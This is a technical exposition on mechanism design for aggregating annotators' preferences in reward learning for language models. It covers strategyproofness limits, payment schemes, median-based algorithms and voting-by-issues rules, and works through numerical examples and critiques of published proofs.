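The proof is short for two voters and three alternatives, A, B and C. Suppose the rule is strategyproof and any of the three can win. Then an alternative can't win if both voters prefer the same other alternative to it. A winner also still wins if voters change their rankings without moving anything from below it to above it, because otherwise someone could gain by reporting a different ranking.

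Suppose the first voter ranks the alternatives A, B, C and the second ranks them B, A, C. C can't win because both voters rank it below B, so suppose A wins. Now let the second voter report B, C, A instead. B can't win, because the second voter would then gain by lying. C still can't win, because both voters still rank it below B. So A wins even though the second voter ranks it last, and by the second fact A wins whenever the first voter ranks it first.

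The second voter can't have the same power over B or C, because there would then be two winners whenever the voters' favourites were A and that alternative. Repeating the argument with the other pairs gives the first voter power over B and C as well, so the first voter is a dictator. (If B had won at the start, the second voter would be.)

Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use a lottery. A strategyproof lottery can only mix two kinds of rule: unilateral rules, under which the result depends on a single voter's ranking (dictatorship is the simplest), and duples, under which only two fixed alternatives can ever win.

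### From elections to reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a reward-learning problem with one prompt, where each alternative is a possible response. Each response has its own feature, which is 1 for that response and 0 for all others, so an annotator's parameter vector is a list of rewards. The favourite gets 1, the second choice gets 1 − δ for some very small δ, and the rest get rewards close to zero, in order of preference.

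Any reward-learning method now serves as a voting rule whose winner is the response the method selects. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. At least three responses must also be able to win. When all annotators agree, the method has to choose one of their top two responses to avoid losing almost all the welfare. If only two of four or more responses could ever win, annotators might all rank both near the bottom.

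The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the method is a dictatorship, unless it is a lottery. The last step is to find annotators for whom a dictatorship is bad, and the table gives an example with four annotators and δ = 0.01.

| | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 0.99 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.9975 |

The method has to give A, even though the dictator barely prefers it and the others get nothing from it. With k annotators, the average is 1/k instead of nearly 1. The proof assumes that the method knows every reported parameter vector exactly, so collecting more comparisons can't improve the result.

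One could try to correct this by choosing B whenever the dictator's preference for A is weak, but a dictator with a weak preference would then have a reason to report a strong one.

For lotteries, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a larger example. Each annotator has a private favourite that is worth almost nothing to the others, and everyone has the same second choice. That second choice could be any of many candidates, so a duple is unlikely to include it. A dictatorship always picks one annotator's private favourite. A mixture of dictatorships and duples therefore achieves little more than 1/k of the best welfare. Getting within 0.01 of that limit takes 400 candidates.

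This step has a gap because it counts dictatorships as the only unilateral rules. Drawing an annotator at random and giving their first or second choice with equal odds is also truthful. In this example, this rule gives the shared response half the time, so it achieves slightly more than half of the best possible welfare.

One can repair the argument for lotteries that draw an annotator and then pick from that person's ranking with fixed odds for each place. Among the first t places, at least one has a probability of 1/t or less. Put the shared response there for everyone, with private favourites above it that are worth about as much to their owners. The lottery then achieves at most about 1/k + 1/t of the best welfare, and t can be as large as one likes. This doesn't cover lotteries that also respond to how strongly the drawn annotator prefers one response to another. For methods without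 a lottery, the original proof is enough. (Random dictatorship guarantees at least 1/k when rewards are never negative, so nobody could prove a lower limit for lotteries.)

### What the limit depends on

The proof for methods without a lottery needs only four responses, and a chatbot has far more possible responses. Even with two responses, where majority vote is truthful, welfare can be low. If 51 of 100 annotators prefer A by 0.01 and the other 49 prefer B by 1, majority vote selects A and achieves about 1% of the best possible welfare.

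The assumption that annotators can hold any ranking is more important. A reward model with few features cannot represent many rankings. With a single feature, such as length, a linear reward function can only favour the longest response or the shortest, and a vote between those two is truthful. With length x and its square as features, the model can represent an annotator whose ideal length is t, because −(x − t)² equals 2tx − x² plus a constant. Such preferences are single-peaked, so if all annotators have them, choosing the median ideal length is truthful by Moulin's theorem.

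But d features can produce any ranking of d + 1 suitably placed responses, so three features are enough for the four responses in the proof. A model with 4,096 features therefore imposes no useful restriction by itself. A developer would need some other reason to believe that annotators' preferences have a simple structure.

Kleine Buening and colleagues instead restrict what the policy can do. They assume that the average feature vectors available to the policy fill a box, so the system can set each feature anywhere within its range without affecting the range of any other. An annotator with a positive weight on a feature then wants as much of it as possible, and one with a negative weight wants as little as possible, whatever happens to the other features. Each feature becomes a separate choice between two extremes, and majority vote is truthful for such choices. Their median algorithm,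 described in the next section, relies on this assumption.

The voting construction violates this assumption, because the probabilities of the responses must add up to one, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. The first example above violates it too. If the features could vary independently between their values at a and b, the system could offer (3/4, 1/2), which would be best for both annotators. The assumption is demanding for a chatbot because, if brevity and thoroughness are both features, it requires responses that are as brief as the briefest and as thorough as the most thorough.

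The 1/k figure also comes from extreme disagreement. In the table above, the dictator's favourite is worthless to everyone else. If the other three annotators valued A at 0.6 instead of 0, the dictatorship would achieve 70% of the best welfare. With 100,000 annotators, the limit is 0.001%, but only if the other 99,999 get nothing from the dictator's favourite response. Annotators who share a language and a set of guidelines are unlikely to disagree so completely, so 1/k is a poor guide to the loss a developer should expect.

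### Keeping welfare and adding payments

The limit applies to methods that can't charge or pay people. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, still aim to maximise welfare but charge participants for their influence. The participants are groups, such as departments of one company or hospitals in one city, that share the cost of fine-tuning a single model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider then trains the policy that maximises the sum of the reported rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for departing from the initial model.

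Groups can't gain by multiplying all their rewards, because no reward may be negative and each group's highest reward must be 1 (or, in another version, each group's rewards must add up to 1). Even so, Sun and colleagues prove that without payments honesty is rarely the best strategy. A group that gives every response a positive reward, and isn't indifferent between them all, can always gain by understating the reward of the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report. If that reward is already zero, the group needs a subtler lie. Sun and colleagues prove that one exists if the penalty is smooth and strongly convex, except when a certain estimate of the group's gain from changing its report is zero for every response, which they argue is unlikely.

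These theorems complement the 1/k limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that truthful methods do very badly in some cases. Sun and colleagues show that welfare-maximising methods give people a reason to lie in almost all cases, though the gain from lying may be small because the theorems set no minimum on it.

The remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, based on the same principle as the charges Dekel and colleagues considered for regression. For each group, the provider calculates what the other groups' total reward, minus the penalty, would have been without it, and charges the group for any fall its participation causes.

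For example, suppose there are two responses, A and B, and two groups of one person each. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the second values A at 0.4 and B at 1. The initial model gives each response half the time, and the penalty is 0.5 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table shows what happens if the first group understates its reward for B.

| | First group honest | First group reports 0 for B |
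|---|---|---|
| Chance that the policy gives A | 0.450 | 0.690 |
| True reward to the first group | 0.725 | 0.845 |
| Payment | 0.058 | 0.236 |
| Reward minus payment | 0.667 | 0.609 |

The lie gains 0.12 without payments but loses 0.058 with them, because the charge rises by more than the reward. With payments, no lie can increase a group's net benefit. That benefit equals the group's own true reward plus the others' reported rewards, minus the penalty and an amount the group can't influence. If the group is honest, the provider is already maximising this quantity.

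The payments also remove the incentive to overstate a group's size. Sun and colleagues prove that the scheme remains approximately truthful when reports contain errors, and that under certain conditions no essentially different payments would work. In experiments with language models, they found that lying could be profitable and that the payments made honesty worthwhile.

Such payments require several things that ordinary annotation lacks. As with the charges for regression, the provider must know what reward is worth in money. Every participant must report a complete reward model instead of choices between pairs. The provider must also know what the model would have been like without each participant. Finding this out exactly would take one extra training run per participant, which may be feasible for 20 departments but not for 100,000 annotators. The provider could replace this part of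 the charge with any amount that doesn't depend on the participant's own report. Honesty would still be optimal, but some participants might then pay more than the model is worth to them.

A developer could deduct the charges from annotators' wages, but one annotator among thousands has so little influence that random differences between training runs could easily exceed the correct charge. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, so they look for a method without them. Charging for influence suits advertising better, since advertisers already bid for it. Sun and colleagues mention work on truthful auctions for that purpose.

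Later work deals more directly with paid annotators. Manyika and colleagues treat pairwise feedback as a contract problem between a developer and an annotator, and define three incentive conditions for it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers phone users who repeatedly judge AI-generated content such as traffic predictions. They may misreport to gain influence or to earn more, so payment can motivate lying as well as remedy it. When workers misreport, existing methods that weight answers by each worker's estimated accuracy fail to identify the most accurate worker. The total loss of these methods grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so they do no better in late rounds than in early ones.

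## Taking the median of separately fitted reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k limit by assuming that the policy can set every feature independently. For that case they propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), an algorithm that fits a reward model to each annotator's answers separately and combines the fits with medians. As before, results below without a named author are direct calculations.

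### The algorithm step by step

Suppose each of k annotators has answered n comparisons, and responses have d features. The developer then takes four steps.

1. Fit a parameter vector θ̂ᵢ to each annotator's answers by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate. It contains every θ for which (θ − θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ (θ − θ̂ᵢ) is at most f². Here Σᵢ is the average of zzᵀ over the annotator's comparisons, z is the feature difference in a comparison, and f is about √((d + log(k/δ)) / n). The chance of error that the developer accepts is δ.
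3. Pick one vector from every region and take their coordinate-wise median. All the possible picks together give a set of plausible medians.
4. Work out each policy's expected reward under the plausible median that suits it worst, and choose the policy for which this figure is highest.

For example, suppose the policy can set a single feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and three annotators have estimated weights of −1, 0.2 and 0.5. If each estimate could be off by 0.3, the plausible medians run from −0.1 to 0.5. A positive setting does harm if the median is really −0.1, and a negative one does harm if it is 0.5, so the algorithm chooses zero. If more answers reduce the possible error to 0.1, the plausible medians run from 0.1 to 0.3, and the algorithm chooses 1. (What zero means depends on how the developer measures the feature. It makes sense to measure from the base model's average, so that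 the algorithm keeps the base model's behaviour when it can't tell which way to move.)

With the larger error, the annotator with a weight of 0.2 can gain 0.2 by answering as someone with a weight of 5 would. The plausible medians then run from 0.2 to 0.8, and the setting rises from 0 to 1. With the smaller error, the setting is already 1, so exaggerating gains them nothing. In this one-feature case, an annotator has a reason to exaggerate only if their weight is too small for the data to distinguish it from zero, which limits what they can gain.

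### What the algorithm guarantees

The first theorem of Kleine Buening and colleagues covers any number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, and whatever the other annotators report, annotator i gains at most

c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by misreporting. The square root is the typical error in the annotator's estimated parameter vector. It grows with the number of weights to estimate and shrinks as the annotator answers more comparisons. The coverage coefficient κᵢ measures how well those comparisons cover the policies the developer might choose. If φ̄(π) is the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, then

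κᵢ = max over π of √(φ̄(π)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ φ̄(π)).

When the features are uncorrelated in the comparisons, the sum under the root has one term for each feature, equal to its squared setting divided by its average squared difference. Suppose the two responses differ by one unit of detail in every comparison but by one unit of humour in only one comparison out of 100. For a policy that adds one unit of each, the detail term is 1 and the humour term is 100, so the guarantee is about ten times weaker than it would be without humour.

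The maximum runs over all policies, whereas showing that a learned policy is nearly optimal normally requires data that cover only the optimal policy. The wider coverage is needed here because the policy that results from an honest report depends on what the other annotators report, and truthfulness has to hold whatever they report. If an annotator's answers determined their reward accurately only near one policy, the others' reports could lead to a different policy, where misreading the honest answers would leave this annotator much worse off. The annotator could then benefit from a lie that corrected the misreading. They can't change κᵢ, which depends on the comparisons they receive and not on their answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that honesty is best when everyone else is honest, for which it is enough to cover the policy that results when all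 annotators are honest.

The second theorem limits the loss of social welfare when everyone is honest. The loss is at most

c · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) · κ*,

where κ* is like κᵢ but covers only the policy with the highest welfare, using the annotator whose data cover it worst. The first term is the cost of using a median, since maximising welfare requires the mean of the parameter vectors. The second comes from errors in the estimates. With enough answers from everybody only the first remains, and the approximation ratio rises towards 1 as the number of annotators grows.

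### The guarantees at realistic sizes

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate linear rewards to people's recorded choices in four domains. The table compares the terms in the guarantees for data sets of those sizes, ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage.

| Choices about | Annotators k | Features d | Comparisons each n | √(d/n) | √(d/k) | k√(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 77 | 5 | 480 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 7.9 |
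| Food donations | 19 | 7 | 45 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 7.5 |
| Trolley problems | 200 | 20 | 69 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 108 |
| Chatbot responses | 2,387 | 15 | 57 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 1,225 |

The constants would make these figures worse. One known part of c is 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the size of the largest possible reward. It grows from about 5 when R is 1 to about 150 when R is 5, because an annotator who almost always answers the same way reveals little about the size of the reward gap. The coverage constant κᵢ is at least √d / 2 if the options in a comparison never differ in any feature by more than the policy's own range for that feature.

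For the chatbot data, κᵢ√(d/n) is then at least about 1 before multiplying by the constant. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, nobody can gain more than 2 anyway, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing at this size. Even with the best possible coverage of this kind, each annotator would have to answer 25d² comparisons to bring κᵢ√(d/n) down to 0.1, which is 5,625 comparisons for 15 features and about 420 million for 4,096.

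The last column is even less encouraging. n would have to be k³, or about 14 billion comparisons from each of the 2,387 annotators, for the estimation term to be as small as the median term. But the factor of k seems to come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The proof replaces the k estimates with the true vectors one at a time and adds up the k errors, whereas a median of numbers never moves further than the largest change in any of them. This fact lets us replace k with √d if the features are uncorrelated in everyone's comparisons (the original step seems to need this condition too). For the chatbot data, the last column then falls from 1,225 to about 2.

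The original bound keeps its factor of k even when all annotators have identical preferences. In that case, if the estimates have independent normal errors, the error of their median is only about 25% larger than the error of their mean when there are many estimates. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to the algorithm's accuracy, although it shows that the estimation error approaches zero as n grows.

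### A gap in the truthfulness proof

The first theorem needs correcting, because under the algorithm as described an annotator can gain from a large lie, however much data there is. The preprint's proof relies on annotators being able to influence each feature separately. But the features are linked because each confidence region is an ellipsoid, so a vector that is far from the estimate on one weight must be close to it on the others.

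Suppose the policy can set two features anywhere from −1 to 1, and every region is a circle of radius 0.1.

| | Estimated weights |
|---|---|
| First annotator, if honest | (0, 1) |
| Second annotator | (0.09, 0.09) |
| Third annotator | (−1, −1) |

The third annotator's weights are the lowest, so the median on each feature is the lower of the other two annotators' weights. If the first annotator is honest, every setting other than (0, 0) has a negative worst case, so the algorithm leaves both features at zero and the first annotator gets nothing.

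If the first annotator claims (1, 1), the median is the second annotator's vector. Either of its weights could be as low as −0.01, but both can't be that low at once within the circle. Setting both features to 1 yields 0.04 in the worst case, so the algorithm does that. The first annotator thus raises their true reward from 0 to 1 by claiming to like a feature they don't care about. More data might shrink the radius to 0.01, but the lie would still gain 1 if the second annotator's estimate were then (0.009, 0.009). The theorem is supposed to hold whatever data the others supply.

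A developer can close this gap by giving each weight its own confidence interval. The algorithm then sets a feature to its maximum if the median of the lower ends is above zero, to its minimum if the median of the upper ends is below zero, and otherwise to the available value nearest zero. An annotator can gain only on features for which their honest interval includes zero. If that interval also contains their true weight, the weight is no larger than the interval's width, so the gain is at most that width times the feature's range. Summed over all features, this bound is of order d/√n with good coverage (ignoring logarithms), about the same as the original guarantee. The repaired algorithm is also easier to compute, because it needs only two medians per feature.

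### Majority vote on each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove exact truthfulness when there is no error in estimating the reported parameter vectors. The confidence regions are then single points, and the policy maximises expected reward under the coordinate-wise median. The policy can set each feature independently, so it sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median weight is negative.

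With an odd number of annotators, the median weight is positive exactly when more than half of the annotators' weights are. The algorithm therefore decides the sign of each weight by majority vote, a form of voting by issues. A weight of 0.01 counts as much as a weight of 10, so collecting d yes-or-no answers from each annotator would produce the same policy. The size of a weight matters only when the data are too scarce to determine its sign.

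The truthfulness of this vote depends on the hyperrectangle assumption, that the average feature vectors available to the policy fill a box. This assumption is stricter than it looks, because a policy's average feature vector is an average over prompts, and an average of sets can fill a box only if each set also fills a box. Every prompt must therefore have a response at every combination of its features' extremes. If 15 features can vary, a single prompt needs responses at 32,768 combinations.

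Wojtowicz and colleagues derived the shape of the attainable set for a system that chooses between two responses to each prompt. Each prompt contributes a line segment parallel to the difference between the two responses' features. The average of these segments is a zonotope, a many-sided solid that is symmetric about its centre. It is a box only if the two responses to each prompt differ in just one feature. Redefining the features could produce a box if all the differences lay along d directions, but the differences across thousands of prompts will lie along far more.

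Without a box, annotators can gain by exaggerating even when the algorithm knows every vector exactly. Suppose the chatbot always chooses between a plain response and one that is one unit funnier and one unit more detailed.

| | Weight on humour | Weight on detail | Value of the richer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Second annotator | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Third annotator | −3 | −1 | −4 |
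| Coordinate-wise median | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

With honest reports, the chatbot gives the plain response. If the first annotator claims a weight of 2 on humour, the median becomes (2, −1), and the richer response scores +1. The chatbot then gives the richer response, and the first annotator gains 0.7. The majority wanted this response, but average welfare falls from 0 to −0.43 because the third annotator dislikes it so much.

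### Policies that respond gradually

A majority vote on signs also requires a policy that goes to the extreme. Developers usually train the policy with a penalty λ for departing from a base model, so its behaviour changes gradually with the size of the fitted weight. An annotator can then gain by exaggerating that size, even with one feature and exact parameters.

Suppose the true weights are the three from the first example, −1, 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose also that response A has one more unit of the feature than response B, the base model gives each response half the time, and λ is 1. If the median weight is m, the policy gives A with probability σ(m). In the table, B's reward is set to zero.

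| | Median weight | Chance of A | Expected reward of the annotator at 0.2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.110 | −0.055 |
| Annotator at 0.2 claims 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.124 | −0.062 |
| Annotators at 0.2 and 0.5 both claim 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.199 | −0.099 |

The annotator at 0.2 wants A as often as possible, and by claiming 5 they move the median to the next report, 0.5. The annotator at 0.5 now has the median report and the same reason to raise it. If both report the highest value the developer allows, the policy gives A almost every time. So when everyone exaggerates, the result is again a majority vote, and the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the base model.

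The median still limits how far one annotator can move the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that when a developer instead pools everyone's answers and the choices are noisy, an annotator always gains more by multiplying their true weights by a larger number. With a median, a single annotator can move the result only as far as the next reported weight. Among 1,001 annotators with weights spread evenly from −1 to 1, that is a distance of 0.002. But every annotator with a positive weight at or below the median has the same reason to exaggerate, and together they can move the median a long way.

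With one feature, honesty becomes optimal again for the kind of annotator mentioned earlier, who penalises departures from the base model exactly as the developer does. Annotator i's net benefit then changes with the median at the rate

(θᵢ − m) · p′(m),

where p(m) is the chance of A. This is positive when m is below θᵢ and negative when m is above it, so the annotator's preference is single-peaked at their own weight and Moulin's theorem applies. For the annotator at 0.2, the benefit minus the penalty is 0.105 if they are honest and 0.094 if they claim 5.

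Whether annotators feel this way is an empirical question. Developers use the penalty mainly because the reward model is unreliable far from the base model. An annotator who understood this might share the concern, but one who wants blunter answers probably wouldn't.

### When the median differs from the mean

The first term in the welfare guarantee, of order √(d/k), implies that the median approaches the mean as the number of annotators grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it by assuming that annotators' parameter vectors are independent draws from a distribution in which extreme values are rare. That assumption is not enough, because the median of the annotators' parameters approaches the population median as more people join, and the population median equals the mean only in special cases, such as when opinion is symmetric.

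Suppose 60% of people have a weight of 0.1 on a feature and 40% have a weight of −1. The median weight is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34. If the policy can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1, the algorithm chooses 1, as the majority wants, which gives an average reward of −0.34. The best setting is −1, which gives an average of 0.34, and even 0 would be better than 1.

Recruiting more annotators makes this worse. In a random sample of 11 people, the minority outnumbers the majority about 25% of the time, and the algorithm then chooses the better setting. With 101 people, this happens only about 2% of the time. The error in the proof is the assumption that a randomly chosen person's weight is unlikely to exceed the mean by much. In this example, 60% of people have weights 0.44 above the mean.

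The median and the mean lead to the same policy if they have the same sign on every feature. Where the signs differ, average welfare falls by the feature's range times the size of the mean weight. Since a median and a mean are never more than one standard deviation apart, this loss is at most the range times the standard deviation of people's weights. More data will not reduce it. Medians are therefore safest on features where the majority and the minority care about equally strongly. They do the most harm where a minority cares intensely. For example, most users might slightly prefer an irreverent joke, while religious believers strongly object to mockery of their faith.

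The guarantee could still be useful to a developer who thinks people should have equal votes however strongly they feel. That developer would not regard the outcome in the example as a loss. But the theorem's measure of success is average reward, and by that measure the median does not approach the best policy unless opinion is balanced.

### Few comparisons per annotator

Fitting a separate reward model to each person requires many answers from that person. With 57 comparisons between options that differ by one unit of a feature, the standard error of that feature's weight is at least 2/√57, or about 0.26. If an annotator's true weight is 0.1, the estimate will then have the wrong sign about 35% of the time.

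This makes the strength of preferences matter again. In the 60–40 example, nearly everyone in the minority gets an estimate with the right sign, because their weight of −1 is so large. Only about 65% of the majority do, so 39% of all the estimates are positive and the median is negative, as the minority prefers. It would stay negative until each annotator had answered about 375 comparisons. If the algorithm uses confidence intervals, it sets the feature's weight to zero instead, because most of the majority's intervals include zero.

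In both cases the majority gains by exaggerating. If its members answer as though their weight were 1, the signs of their weights become clear and the feature goes to its maximum. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under their algorithm, an annotator's best strategy may inflate the size of a weight but never reverses its sign. In their view, this cannot reduce welfare, because it only protects true signs from estimation errors. In the example, however, exaggeration reduces the average reward from 0 to −0.34. Protecting signs improves welfare only if the majority's sign is also the sign of the mean.

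In practice, individual estimates can be noisy. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested each person's fitted rewards on comparisons left out of the fit and measured the average logistic loss, which is 0.693 if every prediction is 50%. The linear model did much better than this for kidney patients (0.285), where people answered 480 comparisons each, and moderately better for food donations (0.447) and chatbot responses (0.512). For trolley problems, with 69 comparisons for 20 features, the fitted rewards predicted 60% of choices correctly but were so overconfident that the loss was 1.005, worse than always predicting 50%. A developer could reduce the noise by shrinking the estimates more strongly towards zero or by sharing information between similar annotators, but sharing would let one person's answers affect another's estimate, which the truthfulness proof does not cover.

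### Nonlinear reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards to future work. The simplest extension keeps the model linear but adds features, such as the square of each existing one. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the same data. For kidney patients, it reduced the loss from 0.285 to 0.263 and fitted 56 of 77 people better. For trolley problems, it doubled the loss to 2.024 because there were too few answers to estimate the extra weights. For chatbot responses, the loss rose from 0.512 to 0.544, though the model predicted 77.3% of choices correctly, up from 74.5%.

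Adding squared features also violates the hyperrectangle assumption. If a feature x ranges from −1 to 1, a policy can average x = 1 only if x is 1 every time. The average of x² is then also 1, so the policy can't combine the highest average of x with the lowest average of x². A developer who adds squares to describe people's preferences more accurately therefore loses the condition that kept annotators from gaining by exaggerating.

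For neural networks, the median of the weights may not preserve even a unanimous opinion. Suppose a network scores a response with feature x by adding the outputs of three hidden units, and each unit outputs the amount by which x exceeds its threshold, or zero if it doesn't. Three annotators have networks with thresholds (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). These are the same units in a different order, so all three networks assign a score of 1 to a response with x = 2. The coordinate-wise median has thresholds (2, 2, 2) and assigns it a score of 0.

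Developers can avoid this problem by sharing one network across annotators and fitting only the final layer separately for each, which brings back the linear model. They could instead take the median of the annotators' scores for each response and choose the response with the highest median. But with three or more responses and no limit on how people may rank them, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their scores.

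Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their guarantees to multi-step tasks, where annotators compare whole sequences of actions, but report no experiments. Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss the algorithm but do not run it. They use their four data sets to compare other rules.

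## Counting votes on each comparison

The median algorithm takes a majority vote on each feature, and it is truthful only if the policy can set every feature independently. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this condition by having annotators vote on each question the system will face. In their model, every question is a choice between two responses, A and B, and the designer knows each annotator's parameter vector. They also prove that standard reward fitting, which often rewarded exaggeration in the earlier examples, becomes truthful if annotators always pick the response they prefer. Results below without a named author are again direct calculations.

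### The impact of a model

Let z be the features of A minus the features of B, so annotator i gains θᵢ · z if the system gives A instead of B. Let p be the chance that it gives A. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a system that tosses a coin:

Uᵢ = average over questions of (p − ½)(θᵢ · z).

The vector θᵢ is the same for every question, so it can move outside the average:

Uᵢ = θᵢ · ψ, where ψ = average of (p − ½) z.

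They call ψ the model's impact. It has one number per feature, measuring how much more of that feature the system delivers than a coin toss would. ψ is like a basket of goods, and θᵢ is the value that annotator i puts on a unit of each. Welfare is the value of the basket, so it is linear in ψ. Two models with the same impact are equally good for everybody, even if they answer individual questions differently.

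For example, suppose a chatbot is asked three kinds of question equally often, and the responses never differ by more than one unit of humour or detail. The table shows how much each annotator gains from A.

| | Weights on humour and detail | A is funnier | A is more detailed | A is funnier but less detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Second annotator | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
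| Third annotator | (4, −1) | 4 | −1 | 5 |

If the system always gives A on the first two kinds of question and B on the third, the humour it adds on the first kind is lost on the third, while its answers to the second and third kinds both add detail. The impact is (0, 1/3), and the three annotators' welfare is 0.67, 0.33 and −0.33.

Welfare is not linear in the model's weights, because doubling them does not double p − ½. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing an impact first and then finding the weights that produce it. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that every impact in the interior of the attainable set (the zonotope described earlier) comes from exactly one weight vector, provided the questions together span feature space. Impacts on the boundary require the model to be certain about some questions, so it can only approach them as its weights grow.

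### Truthful rules as menus

*Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (Barberà and Peleg, 1990) gives a general test for truthfulness, which Wojtowicz and colleagues apply to impacts. A rule is strategyproof if and only if each person faces a menu of results that depends only on other people's reports, and the rule always picks that person's favourite from the menu.

In the library example, the resident at kilometre 7 faces other addresses at 1, 2, 4 and 11. Under the median, this resident can get any location from 2 to 4, but no other, by varying their report. Their favourite on that menu is 4, which an honest report gives them. Under the mean, the menu is the whole road, so their favourite is 7. An honest report gives them 5 instead, so the mean fails the test.

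The proof has two steps. If a rule always picks a person's favourite from a menu they cannot change, lying can only get them another item on that menu, which they like no better. Conversely, under any strategyproof rule, the others' reports determine a menu of everything a person could get by varying their own report. Reporting honestly must get them the best item on that menu, since otherwise they would gain by lying.

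The principle makes it easy to check whether a given rule is truthful, but it does not list all the truthful rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that finding such a list is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a finite set of alternatives, so they study particular families of rules.

### A vote on each question

Under voting by issues, the designer uses each annotator's vector to work out which response they prefer on each question. A function f turns these votes into a number between −1 and 1, and the system gives A with probability (1 + f) / 2. The function must equal 1 if everyone prefers A and −1 if everyone prefers B, and it must never fall when someone switches to A. Majority vote meets these conditions, and so does a rule that gives B unless two thirds of the annotators prefer A.

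Annotator i's welfare under such a rule is

Uᵢ = ½ · average of f · (θᵢ · z).

An annotator's report affects f only through that annotator's own votes. On a question where θᵢ · z is positive, the annotator wants f to be as high as possible, and voting for A never lowers it. Where θᵢ · z is negative, voting for B is best for the same reason. An honest report produces the best vote for the annotator on every question, so no other report does better. Multiplying θᵢ by 100 changes no votes. Claiming a false dislike may change some votes, but only towards the response that the annotator likes less.

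A direct vote also removes the first annotator's reason to lie in the earlier choice between a plain response and a funnier, more detailed one. The plain response loses two to one even though it would give higher average welfare, because the third annotator's strong objection to the other response counts as only one vote.

No voting-by-issues rule can avoid this kind of loss. Suppose there is only one kind of question, and people disagree about whether response A or response B is better. If the rule gives B at least half the time, suppose A's supporters care a great deal and B's supporters hardly at all. If it gives A more often, suppose the reverse. Votes don't record how much people care, so the rule's choice stays the same and it does no better than a coin toss, although a far better policy exists.

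### Random dictatorship in one model

Random dictatorship is a voting-by-issues rule in which f is A's share of the vote minus B's, with each vote weighted by that annotator's probability of being drawn. The designer can draw one annotator for all questions or draw again for each, since the average impact is the same. Annotators do best by answering truthfully even if they don't know the probabilities, as long as their answers can't change those probabilities.

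Carried out literally, the rule needs a separate model for every annotator. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single fixed model can replace them. The attainable impacts form a convex set, so the average of the annotators' favourite impacts is attainable too, and if it is in the interior, exactly one weight vector produces it. (If it is on the boundary, a single model can come as close as one likes.)

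In the humour and detail example, a lottery with equal odds picks A 67%, 67% and 33% of the time on the three kinds of question, and its impact is (0, 0.11). A model with weights of about 0.47 on humour and 0.94 on detail picks A 61%, 72% and 39% of the time but has the same impact, so each annotator's overall welfare is exactly the same as under the lottery. This substitution is fair only if people care about their total welfare over all questions, since someone who cares about one question in particular could object to it.

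The worst cases for random dictatorship involve a few people who care strongly. Suppose 99 annotators prefer B by 1 and one prefers A by 200. Always giving A would achieve an average welfare of 0.505, but the lottery gives A only 1% of the time and achieves −0.495. (The earlier guarantee of 1/k of the best welfare doesn't apply here, because welfare relative to a coin toss can be negative.)

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss is unbounded by constructing an example in which a preference shared by every annotator has no effect on the lottery's results. Suppose one annotator has a weight of 99 on humour and the other 99 have −1, so the average is zero. All 100 have a weight of 0.1 on detail. Response A is always one unit funnier than the other response, but it is one unit more detailed in half of the questions and one unit less detailed in the rest. Every annotator's vote depends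 only on humour, so whoever the lottery draws, the more detailed response appears half the time. Average welfare is zero whatever the lottery's odds, whereas always giving the more detailed response would achieve 0.05.

The loss is small when annotators largely agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss is at most the diameter of the attainable set times the average distance between an annotator's vector and the mean vector. On their four data sets, random dictatorship lost between 16% and 42% of the best possible welfare.

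### What standard fitting does

A developer who uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss may already be running a lottery of this kind. As shown earlier, the fitted weights satisfy

Σ σ(θ · z) z = Σ y z.

Let μ be the share of annotators who pick A on a given question. Dividing by the number of comparisons and subtracting half the average of z from both sides gives

average of (σ(θ · z) − ½) z = average of (μ − ½) z.

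The left side is the system's impact if it gets the same mix of questions as in training and gives A with probability σ(θ · z). The right side is the impact of a system that answers each question by picking one of the annotators who judged it at random and copying that person's answer. Standard fitting therefore gives everybody the same welfare as this lottery, whatever the annotators' preferences are. A penalty on large weights moves the impact slightly away from the lottery's.

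If annotators always pick the response they prefer, each answer is a vote. Standard fitting then has the same effect as a voting-by-issues rule, so annotators gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. If each annotator's share of the answers is also the same for every kind of question, standard fitting is equivalent to random dictatorship.

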